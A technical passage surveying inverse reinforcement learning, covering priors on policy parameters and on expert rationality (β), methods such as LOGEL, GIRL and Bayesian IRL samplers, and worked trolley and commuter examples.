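An expert who has finished learning may visit only a few states. A driver practising on a new circuit makes mistakes, and the corrections show what the driver wants to avoid. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner improves by following the gradient of its own value:

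θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t J_t w

Here α_t is the learning rate. Writing Δ_t for the step θ_{t+1} − θ_t, their algorithm, LOGEL, picks the w that best explains the steps by least squares:

ŵ = ( Σ_t α_t² J_tᵀJ_t )⁻¹ Σ_t α_t J_tᵀΔ_t

If the matrix in brackets is nearly singular, the analyst can add a multiple of the identity to it, which is equivalent to putting a zero-mean Gaussian prior on w.

When the learning rates are known, LOGEL identifies both the size and direction of w, because a larger w produces larger steps. When the rates are unknown, LOGEL alternates between estimating α and estimating w. The steps depend only on the products α_t w, so they don't determine the scale of w, just as when β is unknown.

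The error bound for several observed steps includes a bias from noise in the Jacobians, which only more trajectories per step can reduce, not more steps. This bias had no visible effect in a grid world with five kinds of terrain. There, a single step was enough when the gradient estimate was accurate, and several steps made up for a noisy estimate. LOGEL also recovered the reward weights of learners that used Q-learning and two other methods that don't follow this gradient. The earlier method used for comparison failed on the learner that did follow this gradient.

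In practice LOGEL has to clone a separate θ for each stage of learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) proposes bundling consecutive trajectories and fitting one policy to each bundle, since θ hardly changes from one trajectory to the next if the learning rate is small. Bundling amounts to an infinitely strong prior that θ is constant within each bundle.

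### A prior on θ as ridge regression

GIRL, Σ-GIRL and LOGEL all fit θ by maximum likelihood. No published study appears to vary the strength of a prior on θ in this two-stage approach, so the effects described here are derived and still need experimental testing.

Suppose the expert's action is θ·x(s) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², where x(s) is a vector of state features. Stack the observed features in a matrix X and the actions in a vector A. With a Gaussian prior on θ that has mean θ₀ and variance 1/λ in every direction, the MAP estimate minimises

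‖A − Xθ‖²/(2σ²) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ_MAP = (XᵀX + σ²λI)⁻¹ (XᵀA + σ²λθ₀)

This is ridge regression that shrinks toward θ₀ instead of zero. Van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, use the same estimator to carry results from one epidemiological dataset to the next. They note that it is equivalent to predicting with θ₀ and then fitting an ordinary ridge regression to the residuals.

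The prior's share of the weight is the matrix P = σ²λ(XᵀX + σ²λI)⁻¹. Substituting A = Xθ + noise gives

bias: E[θ_MAP] − θ = P(θ₀ − θ)

variance: σ² (XᵀX + σ²λI)⁻¹ XᵀX (XᵀX + σ²λI)⁻¹

In a direction where the prior has a share p of the weight, it moves the estimate a fraction p of the way to θ₀ and multiplies the estimate's standard deviation by 1 − p. The share is close to 1 in directions where the expert's states hardly vary. For example, a driver who never strays from the centre of the lane provides almost no evidence about how they would correct a large drift, so the prior almost entirely determines that part of θ.

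For a fixed λ, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n, so for large enough n the standard deviation is larger than the bias. These formulas treat the states as fixed in advance, although in a demonstration each state depends on earlier actions. LOGEL's error analysis makes the same simplification.

### From an error in θ to an error in w

The proof of LOGEL's bound shows how errors in θ spread to w. For one observed step with a learning rate of 1, and a Jacobian whose columns are linearly independent, it implies

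‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ ( ‖w‖·‖Ĵ − J‖ + ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ ) / ( s_min(J) − ‖Ĵ − J‖ )

as long as the denominator is positive. Here s_min(J) is the smallest singular value of J. A prior on θ affects both terms of the numerator. Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the Jacobian by its sampling noise plus a constant times ‖θ̂ − θ‖/σ², and the prior's bias and variance both contribute to ‖θ̂ − θ‖.

The error in the step, Δ̂ − Δ, depends on how the prior treats the two cloned policies. If it has the same share p in every direction for both, θ₀ cancels from the difference and the expected step is (1 − p)Δ. With an accurate Jacobian, w then comes out too small by the same factor but points in the right direction. With unequal shares p₁ and p₂, the expected step is

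E[Δ̂] = Δ + p₂(θ₀ − θ₂) − p₁(θ₀ − θ₁)

Even a weak prior can badly distort the estimate of a small step. Suppose a learner's gain rises from 0.70 to 0.72 and the prior mean is 0.5. If the prior has 10% of the weight in the estimate before the step and 5% after it, because the second dataset is larger, the expected estimate of the step is 0.029 instead of the true 0.020. If the first dataset is larger and the weights are reversed, the expected estimate is 0.008.

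When the expert has finished learning, there is no step to estimate and Jw = 0, so the smallest singular value of J is zero. The bound on the error in w therefore uses the next smallest singular value, as in Σ-GIRL's bound. If w has length 1, a small error in the Jacobian changes the direction of w by at most about ‖(Ĵ − J)w‖ / s_{m−1}(J).

Methods that fit w directly have the same weakness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of a joint estimate falls in proportion to 1/n when it is weighted by the curvature of the loss. But errors in directions where the loss is flat get little or no weight, and a small singular value magnifies those errors.

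### The trolley with a prior on its gain

Suppose the analyst's prior on the trolley expert's gain has mean 0.5, while the true gain is 0.8. For the table, we take the expected estimate of k, compute the weights from the exact Jacobian at that k, and find the best policy for those weights. The last two columns give the extra cost of that policy under the true weights, in the original task and in a new one where each push moves the trolley half as far.

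| Prior's share of the weight | Estimated k | Implied q/r | Extra cost, original task | Extra cost, weaker pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth | 0.77 | 2.58 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.65 | 1.21 | 3.2% | 6.8% |

At k = 0.8, the ratio changes 24 times as fast as k, so a small bias in the gain produces a large one in the weights. The effect on behaviour is much smaller, because the cost is nearly flat around the best policy. In the new task, copying the expert's exact gain of 0.8 without estimating a reward gives a cost 8.7% above the minimum, and copying the biased gain gives a cost 21% above it. The badly biased reward in the last row therefore transfers better than the exact gain and far better than the biased one.

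The same prior can produce both of the lower rows. Random noise in the pushes keeps the trolley moving, and the formula for q/r still holds if the expert minimises the average cost per step. After n steps, behavioural cloning estimates k with a variance of about 0.96/n. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 (λ = 100) therefore has half the weight after 96 steps and a tenth after 864.

This prior makes the estimate of k worse. After 96 steps, the root mean squared error is 0.158 with the prior and 0.100 without it. After 864 steps, it is 0.042 with the prior and 0.033 without it. The prior is too narrow, since its mean is three of its standard deviations from the true value of k. A standard deviation of 0.3 would match the error in the prior's mean, and the prior would then slightly reduce the estimate's error after 96 steps, from 0.100 without a prior to 0.095.

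A prior also protects against absurd answers. After 96 steps, cloning without a prior estimates k above 1 about 2% of the time. No positive q and r make such a gain optimal, and GIRL would give effort zero weight. Estimates of k one standard error either side of 0.8 give q/r ratios from 1.6 to 8.1. Under the prior with λ = 100, the range is 0.9 to 1.6, which is much narrower but excludes the true ratio of 3.2.

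### Scores from the wrong policy

The table assumes that the analyst can compute the Jacobian at the estimated gain, which requires a model of the environment. GIRL and its successors use only the true expert's trajectories, so they estimate it by multiplying the feature totals from those trajectories by the score of the fitted policy. This estimate can completely change the effect of a prior.

For a Gaussian policy the score is x(s)(a − θ·x(s))/σ². Using θ̂ instead of θ adds this error to it:

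x(s) x(s)ᵀ (θ − θ̂)/σ²

The error in the score depends on the state but not on the action. If the baseline is the expert's own expected feature totals from each state, the feature totals minus the baseline average to zero in every state, and so does their product with any function of the state. The error in the score therefore has no effect on average, and the estimated Jacobian is right on average however wrong θ̂ is. For an expert who has finished learning, a prior on θ would then have no systematic effect on the recovered weights.

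Without a baseline, the error remains, and a small σ² magnifies it. In the trolley example, a prior that pulls k down adds a positive error to the score. Both feature totals are negative, so this error lowers both entries of the Jacobian. The first entry is positive and shrinks, while the second becomes more negative, which raises the estimate of q/r above 3.2. The exact Jacobian at the same estimated gain would have lowered the estimate. A baseline that ignores the state generally removes only part of the error.

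Ramponi and colleagues derive LOGEL's bound for an estimator without a baseline, which gives the bound its factor of 1/σ². When the observed agent is a learner, a perfect baseline would correct the Jacobian but not the step, which would still depend on the difference between two cloned policies.

### Why the prior cannot supply missing equations

Each policy parameter contributes one equation to J(θ)w = 0. To determine m weights up to scale, the Jacobian needs rank m − 1. The trolley has one parameter and two weights, which is just enough. Now add a third term to the cost, 2c·s·a. The condition becomes

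(r − c)k² = q(1 − k)

With k = 0.8 and r = 1, the weights q = 3.2 and c = 0 satisfy the equation, and so do q = 1.6 and c = 0.5. A prior on k would change the 3.2, but even knowing k exactly would leave a whole family of solutions.

The cause in this case is potential shaping. The squared distance changes by (s + a)² − s² = 2sa + a² in each step, so raising c and r together only changes when the costs occur, and a richer description of the policy would not separate them. If the third term were a penalty on s⁴ instead, the policy family would be the problem. A single gain cannot show whether the expert dislikes all distances or large ones in particular, but adding a cubic term to the policy would provide a second equation.

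Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when states and actions are finite, even a policy with a parameter for every state-action pair leaves at least one dimension of the reward undetermined per state, the same number as reward shaping does. They also note that a zero gradient is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, since it could mark a minimum or a saddle point. Among the rewards that make the gradient zero, they choose the one that penalises departures from the expert's policy most sharply, which is an additional assumption about the reward.

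A prior on θ determines only where the analyst evaluates the Jacobian, and it adds no rows. The number of independent constraints can vary with θ, so a prior might move θ̂ to a point where the rank is higher. The extra equation would then describe a policy that the expert did not follow. Sampling noise can also raise the rank, often giving the estimated Jacobian full rank even if the true one does not have it, so the program returns a single w without warning. The analyst should check for singular values that are no larger than the noise.

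An explicit normalisation of the reward can close the gap. For Boltzmann experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* fixes the average reward in each state, g(s), under a reference distribution over actions, ν(a|s). The first stage estimates the policy, with β set to 1. The second treats log π(a|s) − g(s) as if it were a reward, and solves a linear Bellman equation for the action values Q of an agent that follows ν. The recovered reward is then

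R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s)

This gives exactly one constraint per state. Its error bound has separate terms for the policy and for Q, but a biased policy estimate still biases the reward estimate.

Additional policies that serve the same reward also add equations. In one of Σ-GIRL's tests, two agents walked around opposite sides of some puddles to reach a goal. Ramponi and colleagues could not recover the right weights from one agent alone, but succeeded once their clustering method grouped the two. LOGEL gains equations in the same way by combining several learning steps.

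When a task has a deadline, a single expert's policy can vary enough over time to help identify the environment. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) studies a controller whose best gain K(t) changes as the end of the task approaches. The state changes at a rate of (A − BK(t)) times itself, where A is the system's own motion and B is the effect of the controls. If K(t) were constant, data from this controller could not separate A from B. Yu and Ni estimate the gain first, use its variation to identify A and B, and then estimate the reward weights. They measure the variation with an index, and their error bounds worsen rapidly as the index approaches zero.

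A prior that pulls K(t) towards a constant would therefore weaken the evidence the method relies on. Giving such a prior half the weight at every moment halves the variation and cuts the index to a quarter. Yu and Ni estimate A − BK(t) separately, from the movement of the state, so the prior would not affect that estimate. The regression could then fit the data perfectly with a B twice the true one, and the analyst would infer the reward weights for an environment whose controls are twice as effective as the real ones.

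## Simulated experts: a prior on how random the expert is

Researchers who simulate an expert choose its reward and its β, so they can measure how far an estimate is from the true value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis took this approach in 2011 with a prior on β, which Ramachandran and Amir had left for the user to set.

The prior on β was Gamma(1,1), which has density exp(−β) and mean 1. It puts 63% of its probability below 1 and less than 1% above 5. It subtracts β from the log posterior, so it pulls the estimate towards zero equally hard at every value, unlike a Gaussian prior. The reward had one weight per state, equal to the chance of receiving a payoff of 1 there. Each weight had a Beta(1,1) prior, which is flat between 0 and 1.

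Limiting the reward in this way also restricts β. The earlier expert, who picks the better of two actions 88% of the time, has βw = 2, where w is the difference in reward. Since w cannot exceed 1, β must be at least 2. Under these priors, the posterior median is 3.0 for β and 0.66 for w, and the 95% interval for β runs from 2.1 to 5.9. Further choices between the two actions would not narrow this interval, because their probabilities depend only on the product βw.

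### Two samplers

The posterior has no closed form, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis sampled from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, the program proposes a new pair (w̃, β̃) and either moves there or stays where it is. If f is the density to sample from and g is the density of the proposals, it moves with probability

min{ 1, [ f(w̃,β̃) / g(w̃,β̃) ] / [ f(w,β) / g(w,β) ] }

The proposals come from the prior, so g is p(w)p(β). The posterior f is proportional to P(D|w,β) p(w) p(β). The prior cancels, and only the likelihoods remain:

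min{ 1, P(D | w̃,β̃) / P(D | w,β) }

Line 5 of the printed algorithm appears inconsistent with this derivation, which comes from the paper's text, because the line divides each likelihood by the prior density a second time. A program that followed it would sample in proportion to the likelihood alone. This makes no difference to w, whose prior is flat, but it removes the prior on β. A proposal 3 units above the current β would get an acceptance ratio 20 times too large. If the expert never erred, the likelihood would not fall as β grew, and the sampler would have no proper distribution to converge to.

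The mistake would be easy to overlook because the largest of 10,000 draws from a Gamma(1,1) prior is usually about 10, so the program would still return moderate values of β. Even the correct version proposes a β above 20 only about once in 500 million draws, so it could not find such an expert however long the demonstrations were.

The second sampler, a hybrid Gibbs procedure, also reconstructs the payoffs that the expert might have received. Given the current weights, it draws a payoff of 0 or 1 for every step of the demonstration. It then treats those payoffs as data and draws new weights. For example, a state with a payoff of 1 in seven of ten visits gets a weight from a Beta(8,4) distribution, which has mean 0.67. A Metropolis–Hastings step accepts or rejects the new weights together with a new β. The sampler therefore gives a distribution over the expert's payoffs, but it depends on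 a strong assumption about how payoffs arise.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on two kinds of random environment. In the first, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, though the quarters could overlap. The second was a grid maze with randomly placed walls, where a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. The demonstrator followed a Boltzmann policy based on Q∗. Each sampler drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 2,000. The score was the value lost relative to the optimal policy, summed over all states and averaged over 100 random environments.

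The Metropolis–Hastings sampler recovered rewards whose best policies were better than the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The Gibbs sampler usually did better than the demonstrator but worse than the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. MWAL roughly matched the demonstrator, while Ng and Russell's method and Ramachandran and Amir's often did worse. Longer demonstrations helped the two new samplers more than they helped the older methods.

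An apprentice can outperform the expert in this way only if the model allows for the expert's mistakes. If the analyst assumes a flawless expert, every action in the data must be optimal under the recovered reward. An optimal policy for that reward can then only repeat those actions or replace them with equally good ones, so correcting a mistake earns no more reward than repeating it.

A Boltzmann model accounts for the expert's mistakes, so an apprentice can learn to do better than the expert. Suppose that one action is better by 1 and the expert has β = 1, so it picks the worse action 27% of the time. An analyst with no prior preference between the actions watches 11 choices and concludes that the more frequent one is better, which is wrong only 4.8% of the time. An apprentice that always takes the apparently better action therefore errs far less often than the expert. Methods that only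 try to match the expert's behaviour don't have this advantage. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that a guarantee of staying close to the expert's policy limits how much better the apprentice can be as well as how much worse.

The example also shows that the apprentice may not need to know much about β. Any positive value leads to the same conclusion from those 11 choices, because only the majority counts. The experiment therefore supports allowing for errors, but it doesn't show that a prior on β is better than a reasonable fixed value. The comparison with Ramachandran and Amir's method can't settle this, because that method also had a different likelihood and started from Ng and Russell's solution. A fairer test would have run the same sampler with β held fixed.

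The difference between the two new samplers is also puzzling. Nobody observes the expert's payoffs, so adding them to the model leaves the posterior over w and β unchanged. If both samplers had converged, they should have recovered the same reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis judged 10,000 samples to be enough, and suggested that estimating the payoffs made the Gibbs sampler less consistent. If so, it probably had not explored the posterior fully.

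### Why overestimating β does more harm

Fixing β at a wrong value is equivalent to using a prior that puts all its probability on that value. If the analyst also limits the size of the reward, w can't freely grow or shrink to compensate.

Suppose a commuter takes the fast road on nine mornings out of ten. The analyst initially considers two rewards equally likely. Under one, the fast road is worth 3 more than the slow one, and under the other, the two roads are worth the same. The first reward is the true one, and the commuter has β = 0.73, which gives the observed 90%.

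| β assumed by the analyst | Predicted share of fast mornings if the commuter cares | Odds after ten mornings |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true value | 63% | 6 to 1 that the commuter cares |
| Half | 75% | 19 to 1 that the commuter cares |
| The true value | 90% | 40 to 1 that the commuter cares |
| Twice the true value | 98.8% | 11 to 1 that the commuter cares |
| Four times | 99.98% | 6 to 1 that the commuter doesn't care |

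An analyst who assumes too low a β reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence, but one who assumes four times the true β reaches the wrong conclusion, because a commuter that reliable would almost never take the slow road by mistake. After 100 mornings with the same 90% share, this analyst would conclude, at odds of more than 100 million to one, that the commuter doesn't care. If the reward could take any size, the analyst would instead value the fast road at 0.75 more than the slow one, and would still recommend it.

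### Crossing four true values with four assumed ones

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β with QVIRL, their method for scaling up Bayesian IRL. QVIRL fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal action values. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, along with numbers that determine the correlations between them. The Bellman equation converts this distribution into one over rewards. The conversion involves the maximum of several uncertain values, which is not Gaussian, so QVIRL substitutes a Gaussian with approximately the same mean and variance. The network is trained to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

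When QVIRL was given the correct β, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of the states across 100 random grid worlds. The intervals leave out uncertainty about β, so this result doesn't apply to an analyst who has to guess β.

To test β, they simulated experts with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and trained QVIRL on each expert with each of the four values. They ran all 16 combinations with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. The score was the difference between the probabilities that the expert and the learner gave to the best action.

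With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was more random than it was. With more demonstrations, the assumed β explained more of the variation in the results. Over the whole experiment, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

A likely reason is that lowering β gives more weight to the prior on the reward. Near w = 0, the information that a choice gives about w is proportional to β², so halving the assumed β cuts the weight of each choice to a quarter. The learner then stays closer to its prior and is less likely to overfit one or two demonstrations. This was especially helpful in these grid worlds because Bajgar and colleagues had drawn the rewards from that same prior. An analyst with a poor prior on the reward would gain less from a low β.

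The score measures predicted behaviour, so it can't reveal an error in the scale of w. The advice to err on the low side therefore applies to predicting or imitating the expert, but it may not hold for estimating how strongly the expert prefers one thing to another.

### Fitting β to tasks with a known reward

An analyst who can set the expert a task with a known reward can estimate β instead of guessing it. With w known, the scale ambiguity disappears, and the choices reveal β alone. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this for three kinds of feedback:

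- demonstrations, in which a person controls the agent
- comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better
- emergency stops, in which a person sees a robot's planned path and chooses where to halt it.

They modelled each kind of feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a different set of options, with its own β. The simulated person first gave feedback on four known rewards, five times each, and the program fitted β by maximum likelihood. The person then gave feedback five times on an unknown reward. The environments were 10 × 10 grids with squares in four colours, and the reward was a unit vector of four colour weights.

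They compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the learner's policy is as good as the optimal one and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The fitted β did about as well as the true one. The default did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than a β of 1 implies, but almost as well when the person was less noisy.

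The reward vector's fixed length probably made overestimating β more harmful, as in the commuter example, because w could not shrink to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues show that if someone picks an option worth Δ less than the best one, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). For the commuter's slip, Δ is 3, so this bound is about 1 in 9 at the true β and 1 in 6,561 at four times that value.

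They also try to prove that underestimating β is harmless if the person never errs, arguing that the true reward then has the highest likelihood at every β. The proof leaves out the normalising sum, and the claim isn't true in general. If someone picks the better of two options, the likelihood is highest for the reward vector that separates those options most, which need not be the true one. The simulations still support the practical advice, at least for regret.

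When the default β was too low, it did give a larger squared error in the reward weights than the fitted β, although the regret was about the same. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts of the reward, which can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging may also have contributed, because a low β spreads the posterior over many vectors of length 1, and the mean of such vectors is shorter than 1. If the mean had half the true length but exactly the right direction, the squared error would be 0.25 and the best policy would not change.

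Calibration tasks can also show how strong a prior on β an analyst can justify. For the expert who takes the better of two options 88% of the time, a prior with λ = 100 on log β is as informative as 238 calibration choices. An analyst who uses that prior also assumes that the expert will be as reliable in the real task as in the calibration.

### Experts with systematic biases

In reward learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, developers usually fix β and so treat every kind of mistake as uniform noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes this because random slips tend to average out over many choices but biases don't.

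Ghosal and colleagues simulated experts with three kinds of bias. Some were short-sighted and used too low a discount factor, some gave too much weight to the most intense part of an experience, and some were optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. All of them followed a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 but based it on distorted values, so no positive β described them correctly.

Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for misplaced optimism. When an expert was both short-sighted and drawn to extremes, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases. In another test with short-sighted experts, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

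One explanation is that the best-fitting β hardly varied between rewards for short-sighted experts, so a value from the calibration tasks remained suitable. It varied much more for optimists. But even a stable β that fits well may not be enough to identify the true reward. At a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann policy could imitate the short-sighted expert closely with any of the candidate rewards, and about equally well with each. A better β could not help, because the expert's behaviour was no longer evidence for one reward over another.

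### Choosing what to ask

The assumed β also affects which feedback a learner should request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were reliable, but that comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback. A demonstrator chooses from every possible path, and a noisy one often ends up on a path that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner can leave out such paths and offer two options that differ in an important way.

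In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A learner that assumed 1 for all three did poorly, mainly because it chose the wrong kind of feedback. In another, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and a learner that assumed 10 for all three did poorly mainly because it gave too much weight to the answers. A prior on β that varies by kind of feedback could help with both problems, but a single prior for all three kinds would miss the differences between them.

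### Seven people with assigned rewards

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people, aged 21 to 58. The participants saw how many points each colour was worth, so the researchers still knew the reward. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To test one reward, the program fitted β on the other four.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The game ran at six steps a second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour.

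| Feedback | Did fitting β reduce regret, compared with β = 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Yes | 0.0001 |

This is good evidence that people's reliability depends on the kind of feedback, and that a learner can benefit from measuring it. However, the sample is small, and the 35 trials were not independent because each person contributed five.

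The study can't show that people are Boltzmann choosers. Fitting β also reduced regret for short-sighted simulated experts, which were designed not to follow the Boltzmann model, so lower regret doesn't confirm the model. Testing it would require checking whether people's errors become rarer as the stakes rise in the way the formula predicts, or comparing the model with another account of their mistakes. The simulations can't test how people err, because the researchers chose how each simulated expert would err.

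### Methods that still take β as known

Despite these results, most recent methods do not infer β. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the temperature, 1/β, is known, as Villin and colleagues do. Bajgar and colleagues suggest estimating β alongside the action values in future work.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) learn a reward in one environment and use it to control an agent in another. They set the expert's temperature to 1 "without loss of generality" by measuring rewards in units of that temperature. This is legitimate for a single expert because it only fixes the scale of the rewards. The new agent's temperature is then relative to the expert's, so a value of 0.05 means the new agent's β is 20 times the expert's.

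However, one unit can't fit several experts who differ in reliability. Hao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that data from different experts or institutions may have different temperatures, and that a wrong temperature could affect the reward and the resulting policy. They propose estimating the temperature together with the reward, choosing it on validation data, or designing methods that tolerate a wrong value. Another option would be a hierarchical prior, which lets experts differ while sharing information between them.

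An analyst who can't estimate β can repeat the analysis with several values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this while using IRL to compare AI agents before and after they reason about a choice. The main result is a narrowing of the gap between the agents' beliefs and their actions. Changing β changed the scale of the learned values but not the direction of this result, so the rest of the study uses β = 1. This check is useful for conclusions that don't depend on scale, but it can't identify the right β because of the scale ambiguity.

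Unlike most papers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each reward feature its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to that feature. The robot learns first from ordinary demonstrations, then from a second batch for which it asks the person to attend to particular features. The two batches share one set of reward weights but have different values of β.

This makes the model more realistic, but the scale problem now arises separately for each feature, because each weight w_i appears in the likelihood only as the product β_i w_i. If someone carries a cup over a laptop without apparent concern, they may not mind the risk (w_i = 0) or may not have noticed the laptop (β_i = 0). A second demonstration, after the robot has pointed out the laptop, can separate these explanations if the person now avoids it. It still can't show how much they care about the laptop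 unless the analyst assumes how closely they were watching for it the second time.

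## Simulated experts: a prior on the policy and on its optimality

A Boltzmann model assumes a formula for how the expert errs, while Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf make an assumption only about how much utility the expert loses by erring. A shopper who always buys the second-cheapest basket fits no positive β, because a Boltzmann shopper would buy the cheapest most often. The shopper still has an ε, which is the price difference between the two baskets.

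### From demonstrations to rewards

The calculation begins with the policy alone. With finitely many states and actions, the analyst can put a Dirichlet prior (a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1) on the action probabilities in each state. Updating it only requires counting how often the expert took each action in each state. For a linear controller, the analyst can instead use the ridge regression described earlier.

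The analyst then draws K policies from this posterior, lists N candidate rewards and computes a loss for every combination of the two:

ℓ_ij = max_s [ V∗(s) − V^π_i(s) ], with both values computed under reward j

Suppose a commuter took the motorway on most mornings and the coast road on the others. Two policies drawn from the posterior and three candidate rewards give this loss matrix for a single morning:

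| Sampled policy | Motorway worth 2 more | Both roads worth the same | Coast road worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway on 90% of mornings | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Motorway on 75% of mornings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

For a given policy, each value of ε admits the rewards whose loss is below ε, and the admitted rewards share the probability in proportion to their prior weights. The prior on ε is exponential, with density λ exp(−λε), so the probability that ε lies between two neighbouring losses ε_k and ε_{k+1} is

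exp(−λε_k) − exp(−λε_{k+1})

The set of admitted rewards changes only when ε crosses one of the losses in the matrix, so the average over ε is a finite sum. In the first row with λ = 1, ε has an 18% chance of being below 0.2, where only indifference between the roads is admitted. It has a 41% chance of being between 0.2 and 0.9, where indifference and a preference for the motorway share the probability equally, and a 41% chance of being higher, where all three rewards do. Indifference therefore gets 52%, a preference for the motorway 34% and a preference for the coast road 14%. Repeating this for every sampled policy and averaging gives the posterior over rewards.

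Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf bound the error from using K sampled policies instead of the whole posterior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are finitely many candidates, the expected error in the value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

At γ = 0.95, where values range from 0 to 20, the bound is 6.1 for 100 samples and 0.70 for 10,000. The bound covers only sampling error, so a badly chosen prior on ε would still make the posterior inaccurate, however large K was.

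### What the rate of the prior does

The rate λ sets the strength of the prior, because the mean and standard deviation of ε are both 1/λ. The table gives the probabilities for the policy that takes the motorway on 90% of mornings. Its last column leaves out indifference and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1.

| λ | Prefers motorway | Indifferent | Prefers coast road | Prefers motorway, indifference removed |
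|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 36% | 30% | 53% |
| 1 | 34% | 52% | 14% | 72% |
| 10 | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last column shows the intended effect. A slow rate allows almost any reward, while a fast one allows only rewards under which the policy is nearly optimal. But when indifference is one of the candidate rewards, a fast rate favours it over the obvious explanation, that the commuter prefers the motorway. Every policy is optimal for an indifferent commuter, but one who prefers the motorway makes a mistake on 10% of mornings, and a fast rate counts those mistakes against that preference.

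More demonstrations would not correct this, because they would only make the analyst surer of the 90%, which is already treated as certain in the table. By contrast, a Boltzmann model with the right β gave odds of 40 to 1 against indifference after ten such mornings, because it predicts which way the mistakes should go. Without a formula for mistakes, a consistent habit no longer counts as evidence of a preference. Under a continuous prior, exact indifference has zero probability, but rewards that make the expert nearly indifferent have the same advantage.

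States that the expert never visited add to the problem. The sampled policies in those states come straight from the policy prior, so they are close to random if that prior is flat. Because the loss is a maximum over all states, any reward under which the choices in unvisited states matter gets a large loss. A strong optimality prior then leads the analyst to conclude that those choices don't matter.

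Recent work replaces the distribution over ε with a declared limit on each expert's suboptimality, which amounts to putting all the prior probability on one value of ε. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds imperfect experts with known limits to data from an optimal one. A limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more rules out no reward function, since no policy can lose more than that when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An exponential prior with a very small rate λ has much the same effect. At γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.01, 82% of the prior probability is on values of ε above 20, where every reward function is allowed.

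*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the optimal expert and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every expert's limit. Indifference always satisfies these limits too, so of the remaining rewards, the method picks the one with the largest gap between the experts' average return and the return of a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. In the commuter example, it would pick the preference for the motorway if the limit were above 0.2.

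The main test used 20 × 20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated expert knew one shortcut and supplied 100 trajectories. The table shows how much value the truly optimal policy appears to lose under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Declared limits, ε = 0.1 | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, β = 1 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

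None of the experts was close to optimal, but together they covered all the shortcuts. The likelihood method fitted one reward to their pooled behaviour, so it learned mostly from experts who missed 19 shortcuts out of 20. This result is a good argument for declared limits when experts have different gaps in their knowledge. It is weaker evidence against likelihood methods in general, because β was fixed at 1 and the baseline policy gave the winning method extra information. The limits are usually unknown, so the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

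### Fixing the scale with a Dirichlet prior

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every loss by 10, which would turn the row for λ = 1 into the row for λ = 10. A prior on ε is therefore meaningful only once the analyst has fixed the scale of the rewards.

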